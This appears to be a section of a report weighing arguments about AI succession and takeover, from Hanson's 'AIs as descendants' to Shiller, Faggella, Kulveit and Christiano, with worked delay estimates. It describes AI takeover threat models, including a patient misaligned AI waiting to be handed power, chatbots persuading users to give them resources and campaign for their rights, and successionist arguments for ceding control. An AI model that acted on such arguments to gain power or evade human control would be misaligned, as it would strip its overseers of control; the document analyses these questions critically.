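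If the difference between human and AI futures disappeared completely over time, they would end up equally valuable, and v would be 1 for a reason other than ignorance. But the difference would have to disappear almost completely to defeat the case for delay. Suppose a takeover would leave nothing of value if the AI's goals lasted, but later changes undo all but a thousandth of the loss. Then v is 0.999, and a one-percentage-point cut in risk still justifies 10,000 years of delay if r is a billionth, though less than four days if r is 0.1%. If the AI's goals never changed, the whole loss would remain.

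Barnett finds the long-term effects of both safety research and acceleration so speculative that he generally prefers to do what is better in the short term, while keeping the long term in mind. This is a sensible rule for someone who can't estimate v, but it doesn't always favour speed. A person who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone alive could follow the same rule and support a pause.

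## Hanson's view of AIs as descendants

Barnett suggested that later changes in values might undo whatever safety research achieves. If so, it may not matter much whether humans or AIs control the future first. The economist Robin Hanson, a former AI researcher, has made a fuller version of this argument. He expects our human descendants' values to drift so far from ours that he sees little reason to fear AIs more than future humans. He also argues that AIs are our descendants, and that we should give them the freedom we usually give children who turn out differently from us.

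The drift argument affects v directly by lowering the expected value of the human future, so v can rise even if AI futures are no better than people feared. The descendant argument is mainly about what attitude to take towards AIs.

### What counts as a descendant

Hanson thinks that evolved creatures are reliably wary of rivals who live alongside them, even similar ones, and reliably indulge their descendants, even very different ones. He counts future AIs as descendants because people will make them and because they don't exist yet, so they can't be living rivals.

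Critics replied that AIs are our descendants only metaphorically, because they have no DNA and don't belong to our species. In July 2026 Hanson answered in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* that he means the word literally. On his general account of Darwinian selection, selection favours things that tend to cause similar things, with the same tendency, to exist later. Those later things are their descendants. A thing can have descendants by lasting, by making its neighbours more like itself or, most importantly, by creating new things like itself. So a person can have descendants by influencing how other people behave, as well as by having children.

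The definition covers some odd cases. If you kick a pebble and it knocks other pebbles in the same direction, they are technically your descendants, but they share very few of your features and friction soon ends the line. A nuclear explosion sets off a longer cascade that also ends. A computer virus might continue its line for longer, especially if it could change the copies it made of itself. A novel can have descendants by influencing other writers, though it depends on people to reproduce.

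Since almost anything can count as a descendant, Hanson favours indulging those that inherit more of our features, most need our support, do least harm to our other descendants, and seem likely to spread widely in many circumstances. He expects advanced AIs to meet these criteria unusually well, because they are already inheriting nearly everything in our culture that they can. In an earlier essay for Quillette, *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he argues that developers train AIs to express and value things like laughter, friendship, art and law because they want AIs to fit into our world. Those AIs will then tend to pass the same traits on to the AIs they help build.

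In his post, Hanson doesn't apply the test to an AI that seizes power for its own goals, but such an AI would do much worse on it.

| Hanson's criterion | AIs that join the economy peacefully | A squiggle maximiser that seizes power |
|---|---|---|
| Inherits many of our features | Probably, if Hanson is right about training | Few that would last |
| Needs our support | Yes, at first | Only until it can take over |
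| Does little harm to our other descendants | Possibly | No, because it would kill or displace our children |
| Likely to spread widely | Yes | Yes |

Human children are our descendants too, so even someone who accepts Hanson's definition has a reason to be careful about which AIs to create.

### Whether ancestry is a reason to indulge

A reader of the July post objected that Hanson hadn't explained why anyone should care about having AI descendants. Many people want human descendants because of their instincts and traditions, and calling AIs "descendants" doesn't make people want them too. In the Quillette essay, Hanson calls fighting your descendants "a huge evolutionary mistake". But an evolutionary mistake needn't be a moral one, since natural selection also produced cruelty and tribal hatred.

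Hanson gave a partial answer in a series of recorded conversations, several of which the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrased in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. Hanson says it is hard to know what we fundamentally want, so a theory that predicts one of our preferences gives us some reason to endorse that preference. Favouring your family helps to spread your genes and habits, so he is willing to keep that preference. Favouring Earth over space before anyone lives in space doesn't help to spread them, because everyone who might settle space would descend from people on Earth. He thinks favouring biological minds over artificial ones is a similar mistake. He adds that creatures loyal to their lineage will outcompete those loyal to their present form.

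The analogy with space makes this answer sound more convincing than it is. If we should distrust our fear of AIs because it evolved to deal with human rivals, we should also distrust any urge to indulge them, because that urge evolved to help parents raise children who shared their genes. And the prediction that loyalty to a lineage will win gives nobody a reason to want it to.

Total utilitarianism gives no weight to ancestry, so the descendant argument can raise v only if what AIs inherit from us leads them to create more welfare.

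Hanson's standard for a good future is fairly close to a total utilitarian's. In an interview with Info-Tech Research Group, *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity*, he put little weight on whether the future shares his values. He mainly wants civilisation to grow, as long as its members are about as content as most humans have been, or find their lives about as meaningful. If AIs would fill space with such lives, v could be high from by-products alone.

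Lantz reports that when Grace asked Hanson about paperclips, he called them a cartoonish extreme and said he couldn't imagine an evolutionary setting that would favour them. He may be right if many AIs keep competing, but an AI that had defeated all its rivals would face no such evolutionary pressure. Hanson told the writer Zvi Mowshowitz that he would be disappointed if AIs produced only vast uniformity. He would regret building them if he would have preferred humanity to live some number of years longer and then go extinct.

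Grace also worried that AIs might act much as people do without experiencing anything. Hanson suggested customers would pay at least 5% more for conscious assistants, so companies would have a reason to make them. Grace thought customers might prefer assistants without experiences. Even if Hanson is right about what customers want, they could judge whether an assistant is conscious only by appearances, and their preferences would stop mattering once AIs controlled the economy.

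### Drift without AI

Hanson wrote the main statement of his other argument, *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, in April 2023. It starts from three assumptions:

1. Human cultures can vary enormously.
2. Over the last 100,000 years they have changed a great deal, at rates that roughly followed technological and economic change.
3. That change will probably become more than 50 times faster within the next century or so.

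If so, our descendants will soon have very different values, and Hanson concludes that "our default future was never going to be aligned". In the conversation with Mowshowitz, he listed changes that many people from the past would dislike, such as talking back to authority, caring more about romance than family duty, and no longer worshipping their gods. He thinks arguments had only a modest influence on such changes and that people mostly adapted to a changing world, which he expects to continue.

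Hanson then asks why people worry so much more about AIs than about future humans. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, he attributes this to partiality towards our own side. He observes that people who are more partial to humans also tend to think AIs will be more selfish, more deceptive, better at coordinating a revolt and less likely to have feelings. He sees this correlation as evidence that partiality drives these beliefs. But the belief that training produces alien goals could also explain much of the pattern, because someone who holds it will expect AIs to be selfish and deceptive, and will favour humans for that reason. Hanson accepts that the causation can run both ways.

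How drift affects v depends on which futures it damages. Suppose that, judged by today's human values, the human future would be worth 100 if those values never changed, and the AI future would be worth 5. The table shows three possibilities. Its delays assume that waiting cuts a small risk of takeover by one percentage point and that each year of waiting loses 0.1% of the future's value.

| What drift does | Human future | AI future | v | Break-even delay |
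|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 5 | 0.05 | 9.5 years |
| Lowers only the human future | 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 5 years |
| Takes nine tenths of both | 10 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 9.5 years |

v is ten times as high in the second row as in the first, although the AI future is no better. In the third row, drift leaves v unchanged. Hanson expects AI values to keep drifting after AIs dominate the economy, so he can't assume that drift would damage only the human future. It might still damage the human future proportionally more, because a squiggle maximiser's future would contain little deliberate good to lose.

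Much of the drift that Hanson describes would also matter little to a total utilitarian, because worshipping the old gods or obeying elders matters only insofar as it changes total welfare. The important question is whether future humans would still care about good lives. Grace suggested that a few core values, such as happiness, have changed much less than the rest. Hanson replied that people in ancient times cared less about happiness than we do. If he is right, drift has so far moved human values towards the utilitarian's, and more of it could raise the value of the human future and lower v.

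Drift could also affect consciousness. In *AI is Acceleration*, Hanson points out that we have almost no data on which physical systems are conscious, so people who change their brains and bodies might lose consciousness without anyone noticing. He thinks AIs may undergo more of these changes, and faster, so this danger could lower both the numerator and the denominator of v.

### Carlsmith's reply

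In *Does AI Risk "Other" the AIs?*, Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's case. People fear future AIs more than future humans because they expect AIs to be more likely to kill people, seize property or overthrow governments, and more likely to have values that make the future almost worthless. Hanson rejects both expectations, so he attributes the extra fear to arbitrary favouritism. Carlsmith thinks the argument depends entirely on whether Hanson is right to reject them.

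Hanson supports this denial partly by arguing that AIs will resemble us and partly by arguing that future humans won't. Carlsmith thinks the claim about AIs needs more argument, because companies may train AIs to fit into a human economy without giving them anything like human values. He also points out that fear of someone different isn't always prejudice. If your neighbour Bob likes murdering people and you don't, that difference is a good reason to stop him from gaining power.

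Carlsmith takes the claim about future humans more seriously. He suspects Hanson overestimates how much our values would horrify the ancient Greeks if they had time to reflect. But he grants, for the sake of argument, that human values would drift until our descendants were no better than paperclip maximisers by our standards. He argues that, for anyone who cares about the future having value, "what follows is a need to exert more control".

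The numbers above illustrate his point. In the second row, preventing a takeover saves 5 units of value, while preventing drift would save 90. If humans would waste most of the future, that is a reason to try to stop them, but not a reason to be indifferent to AIs that would waste even more.

Hanson usually responds by asking whether we are glad that the ancient Greeks didn't force their values on us. Carlsmith thinks this is a poor test, because nearly everyone is glad that nobody replaced them with people who had other values. Even beings who wanted to maximise suffering would be glad that we hadn't interfered. A better test is whether the Greeks themselves, after reflection, would be glad that our values differ from theirs. If someone could have convinced Aristotle that slavery was wrong, then stopping later generations from abolishing it would have been a mistake by his own standards.

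But Hanson denies that reasoning drove most of these changes, so he can't easily use this defence. He seems to think that the Greeks would be horrified by us even after reflection, and that we should still copy their restraint. Carlsmith observes that doing so would likely lead to a future that would horrify us too.

Carlsmith doesn't think that steering the future requires fixing today's values forever, because people can leave room for moral progress that they would endorse. He also doesn't think that influencing who will exist amounts to brainwashing anyone. If a boulder is rolling towards a button that would create Sally, who wants paperclips, diverting it to a button that creates Bill instead doesn't alter Sally's mind. But he shares some of Hanson's discomfort about controlling later generations' values, and thinks people who work on AI alignment should too.

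Hanson's main reply to this kind of proposal is that such control would be dangerous and perhaps impossible. He told Grace that reducing the risk of drift didn't seem feasible or fair, since our ancestors took the same risk with us. The forum post *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* quotes his criticism of a proposal that humanity avoid irreversible changes while it works out what to do with the future. He argues that small local choices add up to changes that are impractical to reverse, and that preventing this for centuries would require far more intrusive global coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics.

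These are serious objections to controlling human culture for centuries, but weaker objections to preventing one takeover. If nobody can stop human drift, we will lose the 90 units whatever we do, but the other 5 are still worth protecting.

### Speed and violence

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson told Hanson that the rate of change matters most. He argued that people can accept each generation differing from the last by 1%, even if the differences eventually become enormous, but that an abrupt takeover leaves them much less opportunity to influence what replaces them. Hanson replied that this might be a reason to slow change in general, not AI in particular. He also thought it unfair to compare people today with the strangest AIs of the distant future, since early AIs will probably be a lot like us.

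The total value of a long future hardly depends on whether values take a decade or a thousand years to change. Speed matters because it affects which values prevail. Slow change gives people time to notice that something is going wrong and correct it, and AIs need time to learn from us if they are to inherit our culture in the way Hanson describes. A sudden takeover could make an AI's goals permanent before much of this correction or learning had happened.

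Hanson considers a sudden takeover by a single AI implausible, because most innovation comes in many small steps. He concedes that such a takeover would be less likely than ordinary cultural drift to leave older humans with their property, but he doesn't think drift guarantees their safety either. If a decade brought as much cultural change as a thousand years do now, younger humans might also turn on the old, and he asks his critics how sure they are that this wouldn't happen.

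In another Quillette essay, *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), Hanson imagines working adults killing all the retirees and taking their wealth. He thinks the main deterrents are legal punishment, social disapproval, and the fear that anyone who starts one such revolution may become the victim of the next, though some people credit kindness. He expects the same incentives to restrain AIs. He also advises against enslaving AIs that might resent it, because they could revolt and because their wages would be so low that freeing them would cost little.

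A reader of Carlsmith's essay added that AIs may not form a single coalition, just as clever people don't band together against everyone else. But Carlsmith doubts that laws would keep protecting humans once AIs held most of the military power. AIs would not have the reason to protect humans that police and soldiers have to protect retirees, which is that they expect to grow old themselves. AIs might still want to preserve a legal system that also protected them from each other.

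If Hanson is right about incentives, violent takeovers are unlikely, but we can't infer much from that about how good the future would be after one. He also expects AIs to grow rich lawfully and gradually displace humans from the centre of civilisation. That would still be a takeover if the AIs were misaligned and their control lasted, so v has to average over peaceful and violent takeovers. If three quarters of takeovers were peaceful and preserved 60% of the human future's value, while the rest were violent and preserved 10%, v would be 0.475. Hanson's expectations therefore support a higher v than estimates that consider only AIs that seize power.

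### What Hanson concludes about slowing AI

Hanson opposes a pause. One reason he gave in 2023 was that it was too early, because AIs were still decades away from being able to replace humans at most jobs. That reason weakens as AI improves, but his more recent post, *This Time Is Always Different*, doesn't rely on it. He argues that the last few centuries have brought many unprecedented changes, that people could imagine terrible losses from most of them, and that regions that blocked them have done badly on average. He therefore wants concrete reasons to expect AI to be unusually harmful before he will support blocking it.

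This record deserves some weight, but it is a biased sample for judging the danger of extinction or permanent loss of control, because if an earlier change had ended civilisation, nobody would be here to count it.

Hanson doubts that people would learn much during a pause, because most knowledge about AI comes from using it. If so, waiting would reduce the risk of takeover only slightly and reveal little about v. But researchers could keep studying existing systems while developers stopped building more powerful ones.

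Hanson also thinks that human customs outside work, including those around love, parenting and government, face too little competition and are becoming maladaptive. The host of the podcast The Trajectory describes his view as a warning that our civilisation may collapse and give way to a more adaptive successor. On Bostrom's figure, even if a collapse delayed space settlement by a thousand years, it would lose only a millionth of the future's value. The loss would be greater if the successor was much less likely to settle space or create good lives there.

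For a total utilitarian, a better argument against a pause is that it might never end. Hanson told Grace he feared that humanity would become a "quiet" civilisation, one that controls its descendants so tightly that it never leaves the solar system. He can't think of a committee that blocked a major change until it judged the change safe, and then allowed it. He thinks such committees have typically blocked change indefinitely, and that the powers needed to enforce a global pause would be "scary huge".

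A permanent halt would waste nearly all the resources that Bostrom wanted to use. Suppose that a pause lowers a small risk of takeover by one percentage point, and its only downside is that it might become permanent. If a takeover would leave nothing of value (v = 0), the pause is worthwhile only if the chance of permanence is below about 1%. That limit falls to about 0.5% at v = 0.5 and about 0.1% at v = 0.9. So a small chance of permanent stagnation could outweigh the benefits of a pause, even when v is 0.

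Hanson's usual example of a blocked technology is nuclear energy, which he thinks could have given us ten times as much energy as we use now. But many countries still run reactors, so it is a weak precedent for a permanent worldwide halt. However, he says that outside forces have ended past blockages, and a global pause would leave no country outside it to force a reversal. Governments could reduce the risk of a permanent pause by agreeing on an end date, though they could keep renewing it.

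Hanson does support some milder precautions. He would make developers liable for harm if an AI suddenly improved itself and escaped control, and would require them to train AIs on secure operating systems. He also favours insurance that pays out if AI suddenly takes most jobs. These measures could lower the risk of takeover without postponing expansion much, so they would be worthwhile for almost any v below 1.

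## Successionism and its different claims

Hanson asks people to tolerate AI descendants whose values they may dislike. Other writers go further and argue that humanity should give up its place to AIs, or even plan its own end. Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AIs to replace humanity as the beings who shape the future. People use the word for several claims, which have different consequences for v and for delay.

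| Claim | What it implies about v | What it implies for delay |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement is inevitable | Nothing | Waiting might still affect who replaces us |
| Replacement is permissible | Nothing, since a permissible choice can still waste the future | No objection to waiting |
| Replacement is good if the successor meets certain conditions | Low for AIs that fail them | Supports waiting, if time helps people meet the conditions |
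| Replacement is good by default | Above 0, and perhaps 1 or more | Opposes waiting only if v is close to 1 or higher |

The last row is easy to misread. Someone can believe that almost any AI civilisation would be far better than an empty universe and still put v at 0.5, which preserves half of the case for delay.

### Inevitable, permissible or good

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it for good results), argues mainly that succession to AI is inevitable. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he reasoned that no authority speaks for all of humanity, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He concluded that control will pass to AIs or AI-enhanced humans. This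 argument doesn't address whether the outcome would be valuable, so it applies as well to a squiggle maximiser as to a kind AI. Sutton allowed that the outcome could be good or bad.

If a takeover by misaligned AIs were inevitable, D, the reduction in risk from a delay, would be zero. Delay could still be worthwhile if developers used the time to build better successors. With a takeover certain, the whole future would be worth v, so raising v from 0.5 to 0.55 would justify a delay of up to about 91 years if each year of delay lost 0.1% of the future's value.

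Sutton also compares AIs to children, whom we guide and teach but don't try to control forever. The roboticist Hans Moravec made this comparison famous with his 1988 book *Mind Children*. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit quotes both men in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025). Moravec is less alarmed than many people by the prospect of AIs replacing us because he regards future machines as our progeny, built in our likeness, or "ourselves in more potent form". This is closer to a claim that replacement is permissible than to an estimate of how good it would be. It also assumes that the machines will be like us. Parents can give a child freedom because they can usually count on the child to have ordinary human feelings, and v depends on whether an AI would have anything similar.

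Other people attribute the boldest claim to Larry Page, the co-founder of Google. In his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark recalls an argument between Page and Elon Musk at a party. Musk worried that digital minds might destroy everything people care about, and Page accused him of being a "speciesist" for treating life as inferior because it was made of silicon. According to the book, as quoted in The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, Page believed that digital life is the next step in cosmic evolution and that the outcome is "almost certain to be good" if we leave digital minds free. The wording is Tegmark's summary, so it may be neater than what Page said.

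Page's accusation resembles Barnett's charge against pause advocates, but Barnett didn't claim to know that AI futures would be good. According to The Nation, Page expects many kinds of intelligence to compete for resources, with the best one winning. That gives a total utilitarian little reassurance, because the winner would be the mind best at getting resources, and it might not care about anyone's welfare.

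### Shiller's argument, premise by premise

The most explicit philosophical case comes from Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He argues that humanity should eventually bring about its own extinction, so that the resources we use can support artificial beings with better lives. The argument goes as follows:

1. People will be able to build artificial minds with whichever morally relevant features of natural minds they choose, including consciousness, creativity and the ability to love.
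2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy.
3. These beings could therefore live much better lives than humans do, and they would need fewer resources.
4. If a fairly small sacrifice on our part would make later generations' lives much better, we should make it, even if it changes who will exist.
5. Humanity could die out gradually and in comfort, so the cost to people alive at the time would be low.
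6. Once we can create such beings, we should therefore replace ourselves with them.

The argument's main moral claim is its fourth premise, which Shiller calls the Future Beneficence Principle. He defends it by starting from a more widely accepted claim, that we shouldn't enrich ourselves by doing far greater harm to future generations. Warming the planet for profit seems wrong, even though it doesn't make the future people who live with it worse off, since they would never have existed under a different policy. So the objection has to be that warming leads to less well-being than another choice would have. Shiller argues that if this is a reason against choosing the worse future, it is equally a reason for choosing the better one. He adds that most big policies both help and harm people in the distant future, and that we could hardly justify any of them if only the harms counted.

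Shiller rules out bringing about human extinction by force or suicide. He imagines people choosing to have artificial children instead of biological ones, or each generation being much smaller than the last. He doesn't say that anyone must take part, and he allows that a right to decide whether to have children may leave the choice to each person. He claims only that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing" for our species to do.

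The paper doesn't resolve the difficulty this creates. If nobody may stop people from having children, humanity will die out only if everyone chooses not to have them. A small minority who went on having large families could keep the species going indefinitely.

Shiller answers three objections. The first is that struggle and imperfection make human lives better. He replies that designers could give artificial beings whatever limits were good for them, and that we are unlikely to have the ideal amount of misery by luck. The second is that we could perfect humans instead. He thinks that repairing a body and mind that nobody designed for repair would be harder than starting from scratch, and that humans would still need food and space. The third is that humans are worth keeping for the sake of diversity. He thinks that artificial beings could be far more varied, and that a token human population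 would be enough.

He also lists objections that a sceptic could reasonably raise. Artificial minds may be impossible, or we may never know whether we have made one. Humans may have some value he has overlooked that no artificial being could replace. We may also owe future generations very little, though he considers that view extreme. Anyone who finds the conclusion absurd can treat the paper as an argument against one of its assumptions.

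A total utilitarian will accept the fourth premise. The case for extinction depends much more on scarcity, because Shiller writes about how to use a single planet. In Bostrom's supercluster, leaving our solar system to humans would set aside only about one ten-trillionth of the stars. The argument then supports only a claim about who should live around the other stars, and a human civilisation could act on that claim without dying out.

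The argument also gives very little support to misaligned AI. Shiller opens by calling the fear of uncontrollable AIs somewhat selfish, but his second premise requires designers to have enough control to choose their creations' character. The successors he describes are what their makers want, so they count as aligned expansion in this report's terms. If people might one day create such beings, the human-controlled future is worth more than it seemed, and v is lower.

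Suppose that a future with only biological humans is worth 1, a future full of well-designed minds is worth 10, and a future controlled by misaligned AIs is worth 0.5. If humans would never create the designed minds, v is 0.5. If there is an even chance that they would, the human-controlled future is worth 5.5 on average, and v falls to about 0.09. If each year of delay loses 0.1% of the future's value, the break-even delay for a one-percentage-point cut in a small takeover risk then rises from 5 years to about 9. So a total utilitarian who is persuaded by Shiller has more reason to prevent a takeover than one who expects a human-controlled future to contain only biological humans.

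### What would make a successor worthy

Daniel Faggella, whose podcast The Trajectory ran an interview with Hanson, has done the most to spread a conditional version of successionism. Sutner reports in *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* that Faggella defines a "worthy successor" as an entity that surpasses all of humanity in capability, intelligence, the ability to survive "and (subsequently) moral value". Faggella hopes that such an intelligence would keep "the torch of life" burning by settling galaxies and exploring parts of reality that humans can't understand.

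Faggella also thinks that humanity will probably fade out soon after AIs match human abilities in general. He doubts that people will have much control over this, but said on Sutner's podcast that they might at least arrange "a nice way of bowing out". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites him as a successionist who explicitly opposes human torment and destruction but is still open to humans being replaced.

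A takeover by AIs that fail the test would be a disaster on this view. Suppose that a quarter of the AIs likely to take over would be worthy, each producing a future twice as good as the human one, and that the rest would produce nothing of value. Then v is only 0.5, even for someone enthusiastic about the right kind of AI. It would reach 1 only if half of them were worthy. If waiting allowed developers to raise the worthy share from a quarter to a third, v would rise from 0.5 to about 0.67, a benefit of delay that does not depend on keeping humans in charge.

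Someone can accept humanity's replacement by superintelligent AI in some circumstances and still oppose building it now. An essay in The Nation, which is hostile to the idea of a digital future, reports that Yudkowsky would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to bring superintelligent AIs into existence. The essay treats this as evidence that he shares the outlook of the people building AI, but he opposes building superintelligence now because he expects it to produce something worthless.

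How much delay a conditional view supports depends on the condition. The word "subsequently" in Faggella's definition suggests that moral value follows from capability and staying power. Taken alone, that is a poor test, since a squiggle maximiser that conquered a galaxy would have plenty of both. A total utilitarian would want to know whether anyone in its civilisation felt anything, and whether their lives were good. The cosmologist Martin Rees came closer to this on Faggella's podcast, in an episode that Faggella, in *Martin Rees*, subtitled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". Even consciousness isn't sufficient, because a conscious civilisation could be miserable. (Christiano has proposed conditions of another kind, which concern how an AI would treat others.)

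### The case against replacement

Kulveit's essay lists a few arguments against successionism. Most people want their children to inherit the future, so he expects that replacement would come about mainly through force or trickery, neither of which would make it legitimate. He also thinks that people alive today have no right to choose extinction for everyone who might come later, and that doing so would betray the ancestors who struggled to get us here.

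These objections would apply even if v were above 1, just as a burglar who would make better use of your house still has no right to it. The objections are good reasons to prevent a takeover if you believe people have rights that a better outcome can't override. Total utilitarians don't believe this, and they will find the appeal to ancestors the least persuasive of the objections, since nothing we do now can change how well our ancestors lived.

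Replacement might also deprive people of something while they are still alive. Much of what we do depends on the hope that others will carry it on. The philosopher John Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that creating such offspring could make our own lives more meaningful, partly by providing a "collective afterlife", meaning human-like lives that continue after we die. So the wish for human projects to continue isn't clearly a reason to prefer biological heirs. A historian may be content for AIs to go on reading and correcting her work, though a couple hoping for great-grandchildren probably won't accept robots instead. Both would lose what they hoped for if the heirs cared only about squiggles.

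Kulveit's most useful argument against successionism is that its defenders often switch between a modest claim, that some form of succession may happen one day and might even be desirable, and an ambitious one, that the forms likely to happen if nobody prevents them are good. Evidence for the modest claim doesn't raise v, which averages over the AIs that would actually take control. Kulveit would accept a handover if a much wiser humanity chose it after reflection, but thinks people are still very far from the limits of how wise they could become, individually or together.

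Most of the essay is about why successionism might spread whether or not it is true. Kulveit starts with the discomfort of people who work on AI. They want to think of themselves as good, but most know the argument that their work could end in catastrophe. They may also be sad that machines will surpass them, dread extinction, want to be on the winning side of history, and have learned to associate technology with progress. An ideology in which it is good for AI to replace humanity relieves all of these tensions and makes the people building AI heroes.

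He thinks such an ideology can be built from familiar ideas. Contempt for human cruelty makes our disappearance seem less sad. Opposition to racism and concern for animals provide a reason to treat loyalty to humans as bigotry. Talk of evolution or thermodynamics makes replacement look like a law of nature. AIs may also spread some of these ideas, because chatbots that claim to be conscious can win sympathy and resources from their users.

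Critics in the discussion of *The Memetics of AI Successionism* pointed out that people can tell a similar story about almost any belief. One cited the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that fear of AI catastrophe appeals to people partly because it makes them feel they have secret and important knowledge. This critic thought many successionists had reached their views by reasoning about consciousness and value. Kulveit answered that philosophical questions about value are so hard that people can find profound-sounding reasons for nearly anything, so they tend to end up with whatever suits their existing beliefs. He added that almost no philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he described.

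The critics are right that this explanation can't show that successionism is false. It is a reason to give little weight to how many people in the AI industry are successionists, much as we would discount a tobacco company's opinion about smoking. But it doesn't refute Shiller's premises, which a reader can check one by one, and it provides no estimate of v. By the same standard, pause advocates who find successionism repulsive shouldn't treat that reaction as evidence about what an AI civilisation would be like.

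### Handing over control on purpose

Most of these writers imagine humans handing over power voluntarily, while the usual argument for delay is about AIs seizing it. Voluntary handover became the subject of a public dispute in November 2026. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* recounts a report by the news site Axios, based on unnamed sources, that many people at the AI company Anthropic thought humanity should give up some decisions to superintelligent systems. Critics call this "handoverism". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied holding this view. He wrote that the case against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI", and distinguished AIs that govern from AIs that do a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a drug.

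Meta's Alexandr Wang had already said that people should not accept a handover, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had called losing all control in exchange for a cure for cancer "a terrible sales pitch". The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* notes that Amodei didn't address some of his earlier remarks, including a prediction in late 2024 that AI systems would be "the leaders" and give orders to humans. Predicting this doesn't mean he endorsed it, so the remark doesn't contradict his denial.

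Amodei's argument is about legitimacy. He doubts that autocracy governs better than democracy, but says that greater efficiency would not justify autocracy anyway. Someone could therefore agree with him completely and still think that an AI-run future would contain more welfare than a human-run one. People who believe that humans are entitled to steer civilisation because they built it, however clever machines become, could think so too. Participants in the dispute have made strong claims about who should decide, but have said very little about what AIs would do with the resources of space.

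The value of the future depends most on whether the AIs that receive power are aligned. If they are, the result is a form of aligned expansion, and its value belongs in the denominator of v. If people wrongly believe they are aligned, the result is a peaceful AI takeover.

A mistaken handover might turn out better than a violent takeover, because seizing power is a sign of failed training in a way that accepting it isn't. But this is weak reassurance, since a patient AI with worthless goals would also prefer to wait until people gave it what it wanted. Its ability to persuade them wouldn't show that it deserved their trust. Kulveit observes that some versions of the chatbot GPT-4o, which haven't made much progress in moral philosophy, have already persuaded users to give them resources and campaign for their rights.

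How sure people should be before handing over control depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose continued human control is worth 10, a handover to aligned AIs is worth 15 because they would waste less, and a handover to AIs that only seem aligned is worth 2. If they had to choose today, total utilitarians should hand over control only if they were more than about 62% confident that the AIs were aligned. If a handover to AIs that only seem aligned were worth 8 instead, about 29% would be enough.

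Waiting to find out whether the AIs are aligned is usually better than either choice. At 80% confidence that they are, handing over immediately is worth 12.4 on average. If a delay would reveal the answer for certain, and people kept control when the AIs were misaligned, the average would rise to 14. That would justify waiting up to 114 years if each year of delay lost 0.1% of the future's value, or 29 years if a future controlled by misaligned AIs were worth 8. No real test would be so reliable, but even someone eager to give AIs the universe should be willing to spend a long time checking whether they are aligned.

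People may not get to make this choice deliberately. A company whose AIs do its research, negotiate its contracts and allocate its money might fall behind competitors whenever a human manager slowed it down, so its owners would have a reason to reduce human oversight. If that happened throughout the economy, control could pass to AIs through many separate decisions that nobody intended as a handover. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* adds that an ideology could have the same result by convincing people to let AIs set humanity's goals. In either case, nobody would have checked whether the successors met Faggella's conditions or Shiller's, and competition would have selected the AIs for being useful to their owners, not for what they would do once they no longer needed owners.

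## When an unaligned AI would be a good successor

Faggella and Shiller describe ideal successors. In his 2018 essay "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?", Christiano asked a more practical question: if aligning AI proves too hard, could people build another kind of AI that they would be content to leave in charge?

Under Christiano's narrow definition, an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. An AI that buys you apples because it mistakenly thinks you prefer them to oranges is still aligned. An AI pursuing goals of its own is unaligned, even if those goals would lead it to fill the galaxy with wonderful lives.

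Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of aligned AI. If extinction is worth nothing, the gamble is worth 0.9 on the scale used for v, so a good successor has to achieve at least 90% of the value of aligned AI. The standard is higher if aliens would eventually settle the space we left empty. If that made extinction worth 0.25, a good successor would have to achieve 0.925. He is asking what the AI would do with other stars and galaxies, and mostly sets aside what would happen to people on Earth.

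When he wrote the essay, he guessed that unaligned AIs flourishing on their own terms would recover about 25% of the value people lose by failing to align AI. He was very uncertain, and said that more thought could move the figure to 0% or above 90%. If his guess is treated as an estimate of v, and each year of delay loses 0.1% of the future's value, then cutting a small takeover risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of about seven and a half years.

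In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Christiano said that if a future controlled by an AI were half as good as ours, avoiding it would be half as important as avoiding extinction, and that a factor of two would not be decisive. That factor would still roughly halve the longest pause worth accepting.

### Caring about an AI and trusting it

Moravec and Sutton compare AIs to children, but Christiano thinks comparing them to companies would be just as accurate. An automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe, doing some strange equivalent of maximising profit, and it isn't obvious that this would be worth anything. He doesn't think either comparison can settle whether an unaligned AI would be a good successor. Barnett quotes part of this discussion in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* and suggests that low estimates of v often come from picturing every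 unaligned AI as a paperclip maximiser.

Christiano's main complaint is that people confuse whether an AI is a moral patient with whether it would be good for the AI to get what it wants. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, gave the example of pigs. Wiblin thinks we should make pigs' lives good, but he wouldn't give them a large share of the economy to organise as they liked. Similarly, an AI might deserve kind treatment even if it would do something worthless with a galaxy.

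This confusion could be dangerous because developers can train AIs to seem sympathetic. Christiano told 80,000 Hours that he could imagine a world full of charming, persuasive AIs that want "random garbage" and plead eloquently for their rights. He expects people to worry more about being bigoted towards such AIs than about what the AIs would do with power. Wiblin thought society would refuse to let machines own property, but Christiano replied that the AIs would be the most effective lobbyists on the issue. He said he held these views with something like 40% confidence. He also thinks AIs will probably deserve moral consideration at some point. He proposes studying what AIs are actually like before the question becomes politically charged.

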